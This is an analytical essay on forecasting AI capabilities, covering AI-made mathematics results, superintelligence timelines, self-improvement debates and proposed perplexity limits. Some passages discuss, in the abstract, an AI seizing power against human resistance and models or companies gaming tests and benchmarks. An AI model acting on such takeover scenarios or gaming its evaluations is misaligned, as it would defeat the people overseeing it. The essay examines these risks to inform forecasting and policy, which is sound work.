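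On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved about 234 of the 372 (63%) and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The papers covered 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking of the most important problems in mathematics.

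The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 6 out of 10 on First Proof, because First Proof uses problems that a mathematician has already solved, while OpenAI used problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

Suppose a person and a machine are equally good, and each can solve a random half of all problems. On a test of only the problems the person has solved, the person scores 100% and the machine 50%, which makes the machine look worse than it is. On a test of only the problems the person hasn't solved, the person scores 0% and the machine still scores 50%, which makes the machine look better than it is.

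A fairer question is how quickly people were solving the same kind of problem. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half were still unsolved after a century. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about one in 300 in six months. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the latest six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

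The solutions were also cheap. According to Leech and colleagues, each published result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI would have spent about $1,700 to $17,000 on each complete solution, which is less than a mathematician earns in a few months.

One result from October concerned the *Riemann hypothesis*, which is about how closely a known formula matches the number of primes. The model proved that the formula's count of primes up to *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), which is about 10^70 when *x* is 10^80. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens called this a result "that I thought was complete science fiction".

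The full hypothesis reduces the error to roughly the square root of *x*, or 10^40 in the same example. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved it. Pagel (2026) says in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

AI often had some human help, but not every solution needed a large human contribution. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only when the core ideas clearly came from AI, so it left out one joint solution whose authors said they could not separate their reasoning from the AI's. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with human–AI teams is still reasonable for that kind of work, but it is harder to apply to hundreds of papers that a model produced in about three hours each.

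Much of the model's advantage may come from knowing so many fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used a construction that he had used in unexpected settings. A specialist in either problem might never have come across the construction. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for single cases that break a rule.

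These results are strong evidence against Lee's expectation that AI will level off when it reaches the limits of human knowledge. In mathematics, a learner that has read every textbook can still create new knowledge by reasoning, and a computer can check whether the new work is right. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to have practical value once people, or AI, understand the new ideas.

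### Which kinds of task have the most room?

Lee's argument works better for tasks where new knowledge requires slow experiments. For example, Thomas Edison tried about 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament.

Lee put this objection to Bostrom, who replied that a superintelligent designer could choose designs that don't need much testing. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without anyone measuring them. This is a good reply when the designer can choose from many designs, but a doctor can't choose a human body that is easier to treat.

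| Type of task | Example | Room above the best people | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, with answers a computer can check | Proving theorems | Very large | The difficulty of the problems and the cost of computing |
| Noisy | Forecasting elections | Unclear, and perhaps small on each question | Chance, and information that nobody has |
| Dependent on slow experiments | Developing drugs | Large in choosing what to test, but small in how long each test takes | The time and equipment that tests need |
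| Dependent on other people's choices | Persuasion and negotiation | Unknown against trained people | Others can refuse, adapt or keep information secret |

Some work doesn't fit any of these types well. In METR's judgement tasks, for example, even experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Many jobs also combine several types. A drug company has to find a promising molecule, test it on patients, predict demand and persuade regulators. An AI could be far better than people at the first step and only slightly better at the others.

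Even a slight advantage can add up over thousands of decisions, as it did for the poker program Libratus, so it would help more in investing than in deciding whether to start a war.

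## What should forecasts of AI risk take from this evidence?

Forecasts of AI risk should start from the abilities each danger requires, because a limit on how many things an AI can do well would make some dangers much less likely and hardly affect others. A program that can break into almost any computer is dangerous even if it can't write a novel. But an AI that seized power while people tried to stop it would probably have to beat them at many things.

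### Which dangers require broad ability?

In 2014 Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI gain power: improving AI, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. He thought that an AI with only the first might use it to acquire the others.

Some arguments that AI will cause human extinction assume nearly the whole list. For example, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including scientific and military ones. Other dangers require much less:

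| Danger | Abilities it requires | How much a limit on breadth would help |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or governments use AI to attack computer systems | Hacking | Very little |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Biology, plus practical laboratory work | Very little, though the laboratory work is a separate obstacle |
| One country uses AI to overpower its rivals | Weapons research, production and strategy | Somewhat |
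| Automated AI research produces systems that nobody can control | AI research first, then other abilities | It depends on whether skill at AI research leads to the others |
| AI takes power against human resistance | Most of Bostrom's list | A lot against a single system, less against a team of specialists |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of Bostrom's six abilities has a 50% chance of becoming superhuman by a certain date. If each develops independently of the others, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be superhuman by then and less than a 2% chance that all six will. If the abilities always arrive together, both chances are 50%. Weak transfer therefore makes it less likely that an AI has everything it needs to take over, but more likely that somebody has at least one dangerous ability.

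Hacking may already be an example. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software this year. Such abilities also get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if AI gained no new abilities.

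Someone can reject predictions of superintelligence and still worry about AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence, but thinks that trying to could do harm.

### Using the gap between people as a ruler

Some prominent forecasts define superintelligence by the gap between the best people and typical ones. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out four steps. They assumed that the first would happen in March 2027 and that nobody would increase the computing power used in training.

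| Step | What the AI can do | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's work, but faster and cheaply | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
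| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The last step adds breadth, and its date is by far the least certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers alone would need 95 years for it, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to a million years. They expected AI to speed up this work at least 250-fold, which would reduce 95 years to about four and a half months or less. But if AI could not speed up 5% of the work, such as waiting for real-world results, the step would take about five years.

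The meaning of "twice the gap" also depends on the scale. Suppose the best researcher is worth four typical ones, and an AI is ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the typical. The AI would be worth 10 typical researchers on a linear scale, but 64 on the logarithmic scale that Kokotajlo and Lifland used.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the gap in standard deviations instead. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent one is 9 above. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 9 billion billion would be that far above the median, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The forecasters therefore imagine drawing researchers from many parallel Earths. This measures how rare such a researcher would be, but we have no data on how much better their research would be.

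Chess shows how much the comparison group matters. Magnus Carlsen's rating of 2840 is 340 points above the 2500 that a grandmaster needs. Adding twice that gap to his rating puts the threshold for superintelligence at chess at 3520, which Stockfish, at about 3800, easily exceeds. Comparing Carlsen with a club player rated 1600 instead raises the threshold to 5320, far above Stockfish's rating. The AI Futures Project tries to standardise the comparison by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained for the job.

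The rule also fails where the best people are already close to the best possible performance. Suppose that on a set of election questions a typical forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.24, the best forecaster has 0.21 and the best possible score is 0.20. To beat the best forecaster by twice the gap between the two people, an AI would need an expected score of 0.15, which is impossible. The 2025 model requires such a lead in 95% of American jobs that people can do remotely. If more than 5% of those jobs leave too little room for that lead, no AI could qualify.

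We also can't tell how far AI will surpass people from how quickly it catches up with them. Go programs and AI forecasters both caught up with the best people quickly, but only the Go programs have gone far past them. The model estimates how fast AI's research judgement will improve partly from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures.

These problems matter less for another milestone in the model, *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI must be broadly capable, but it doesn't have to outperform people by any particular margin. It is also more useful for most risk forecasts, because a million copies of an AI no better than the best experts could still be very powerful.

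### What the November 2026 update adds

In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it was closer to 75%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

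Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

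In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only AI research. Many people with later forecasts accept that AI may soon automate AI research but doubt that this will quickly produce expertise in everything else. METR's findings provide no evidence on whether it will.

Suppose the findings raise someone's estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 30% to 60%. If they think such a system has a 60% chance of leading to TED-AI by the end of that year, their estimate for TED-AI rises from 18% to 36%. If they think the chance is only 10%, their estimate rises from 3% to 6%.

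Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up research so much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep using the latest models instead of an older one, the median answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Part of Anthropic's acceleration could also come from running more experiments on more computers.

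Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, but expects TED-AI to follow quickly because such a researcher could build better AI.

### Would automated AI research lead to everything else?

Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) is the most direct argument against this last step. The title refers to *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests but only seem to approach superintelligence.

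This is a problem even in programming, where the tests are unusually good. Reed cites evidence that the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that one popular benchmark's automatic grader accepts. It would be much harder to test whether a model was getting better at winning a presidential election.

Reed adds that developers currently seem to improve models piece by piece. Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on a task to correct one failure in a leading model. If practice at such tasks transferred widely, Reed says, AI companies should have shown it by now.

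An AI might avoid the problem by learning quickly on the job. It could be deployed as a novice and soon become an expert. Reed replies that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test the methods on.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the strongest answer to arguments of this kind, though it doesn't name Reed. AI researchers can measure general learning ability without access to the whole economy. For example, they can check how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Better learning methods then help in many fields. Researchers invented the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works well for images.

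Patel also argues that improving training data does not usually require experts in each subject. A study Patel commissioned found that better data explained more of the progress in basic language-model training since 2019 than better network designs. But the data improved mainly because AI researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples.

The rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 supports Patel's argument, though only for tasks with quick feedback. The transformer example is also only partly reassuring, since the method carried over to images but each model still had to learn from a huge number of them. Patel's argument is therefore strong for fields with plenty of data or quick feedback, but Reed's is stronger for fields with neither, such as leading a country through a war.

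Lambert (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, and expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years but not to become very different in kind.

Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI research inside AI companies, but this doesn't follow for hacking. A computer can check whether an attack on another computer succeeded, so a model can practise hacking inside the data centre. Even if Reed is right about other fields, a company could develop dangerous hacking ability before the public sees any sign of it.

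### Accepting rapid progress but doubting sudden change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations will mostly determine. They take seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

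Pointing out an obstacle does not settle what AI can achieve. If clinical trials prevent AI from curing diseases quickly, for example, forecasters should ask whether trials could be faster. They should also ask whether the limits on AI itself could be overcome, because companies have a strong incentive to overcome them.

Kapoor and colleagues also want society to build *resilience* to AI failures and attacks instead of relying only on making models safe. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is safer whether the attacker is a broad superintelligence or a criminal with a very good hacking program.

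In a separate post, Narayanan predicts that even if AI can do every task people know how to specify, people will still be essential for the hard-to-define work between tasks. Relying on people would slow progress but help them stay in control. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on preventing AI research that runs without people, because such research would remove that protection.

The philosopher Dan Williams is also sceptical of sudden change, but points out that the best sceptical arguments are about its speed and scale. They give reasons to expect AI to improve itself more slowly, have more uneven abilities and transform society more gradually than its most excited observers think, but not to doubt those observers' view of where AI is heading. Williams adds that sceptics have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve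 a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Most of the arguments about human expertise concern how soon AI will gain broad ability, since weak transfer would mainly delay it. But timing matters a great deal for policy. A government with 20 years could train inspectors and replace insecure software, while one with a single year might only have time for emergency measures. As Mowshowitz argues, a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

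### How much should human transfer change a forecast?

We can estimate this with *Bayes' rule*, which describes how to change a probability given new evidence. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that broad superhuman AI is feasible, then learns that human training rarely transfers far. Human brains and lifespans could produce this result whether or not such an AI is feasible, so the finding is nearly as likely in either case. If its probability is 90% when broad superhuman AI is feasible and 95% when it isn't, the odds change from 1 to

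1 × 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95,

and the forecaster's probability falls from 50% to about 49%.

Someone who thinks transfer is weak because the tasks themselves have little in common should change their mind more, since a machine would face the same tasks. If they lowered the 90% to 70%, their probability would fall to 42%.

Adjusting the probability separately for each study of chess, music or brain training would be a mistake, because all the studies are about the same kind of brain. Ten adjustments like the first would lower it to 37%.

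Experiments on AI could change the forecast much more. Suppose researchers train a model heavily on mathematics and programming, then test whether its judgement improves in other fields. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of improvement if broad superhuman AI is feasible, and a 30% chance if it isn't. An improvement would raise the forecast from 49% to about 65%, and no improvement would lower it to about 35%.

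### Why forecasts of "AGI" differ so much

Forecasters often disagree partly because they are predicting different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
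| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The institute published its survey in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey's milestone is much harder to reach than minimal AGI, because an AI could match typical people at every mental task and still be a poor tax lawyer or adviser to surgeons.

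But the definitions don't explain the whole difference. The institute's panel answered before METR's findings and the autumn's advances in mathematics, and its members may be more cautious. People also disagree about the same milestone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

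A milestone can be much less likely if it requires AI to master every occupation rather than almost every one. Suppose there are 20 occupations, and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each by 2035. If progress in each is independent, the chance that it masters all 20 is only 12%, but the chance that it masters at least 19 is 39%. If the occupations all depend on the same breakthrough, both chances are 90%. So people who expect little transfer between occupations should give much later dates for milestones that allow no exceptions than for those that allow a few.

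The wording of a question can change a forecast even when the range of abilities it covers is about the same. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of every occupation to become possible only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be similar. Forecasters of risk should therefore name the abilities they mean rather than rely on a general date for "AGI".

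### Can one number limit AI?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring how far AI exceeds human ability with *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives the correct next word a 25% probability every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

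A single measure such as perplexity would make limits easier to agree on and check, but abilities can develop unevenly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a curve of rapidly growing intelligence assumes we can rank all minds on one scale. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a dangerous change in one field. If 0.1% of the test text is about hacking, and predictions there are about as hard as elsewhere, a model that halved its average prediction error on that text would reduce its overall error by only 0.05%.

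Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's work without making it better at predicting text.

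This last objection is especially important for risk, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check. A company that has reached the limit might stop adding general knowledge and train its model harder on programming, hacking and AI research. The limit could then slow the growth of broad ability while pushing companies to develop the narrow abilities that several of the dangers require. Regulators could add separate tests for those abilities, though companies might learn to game them too.
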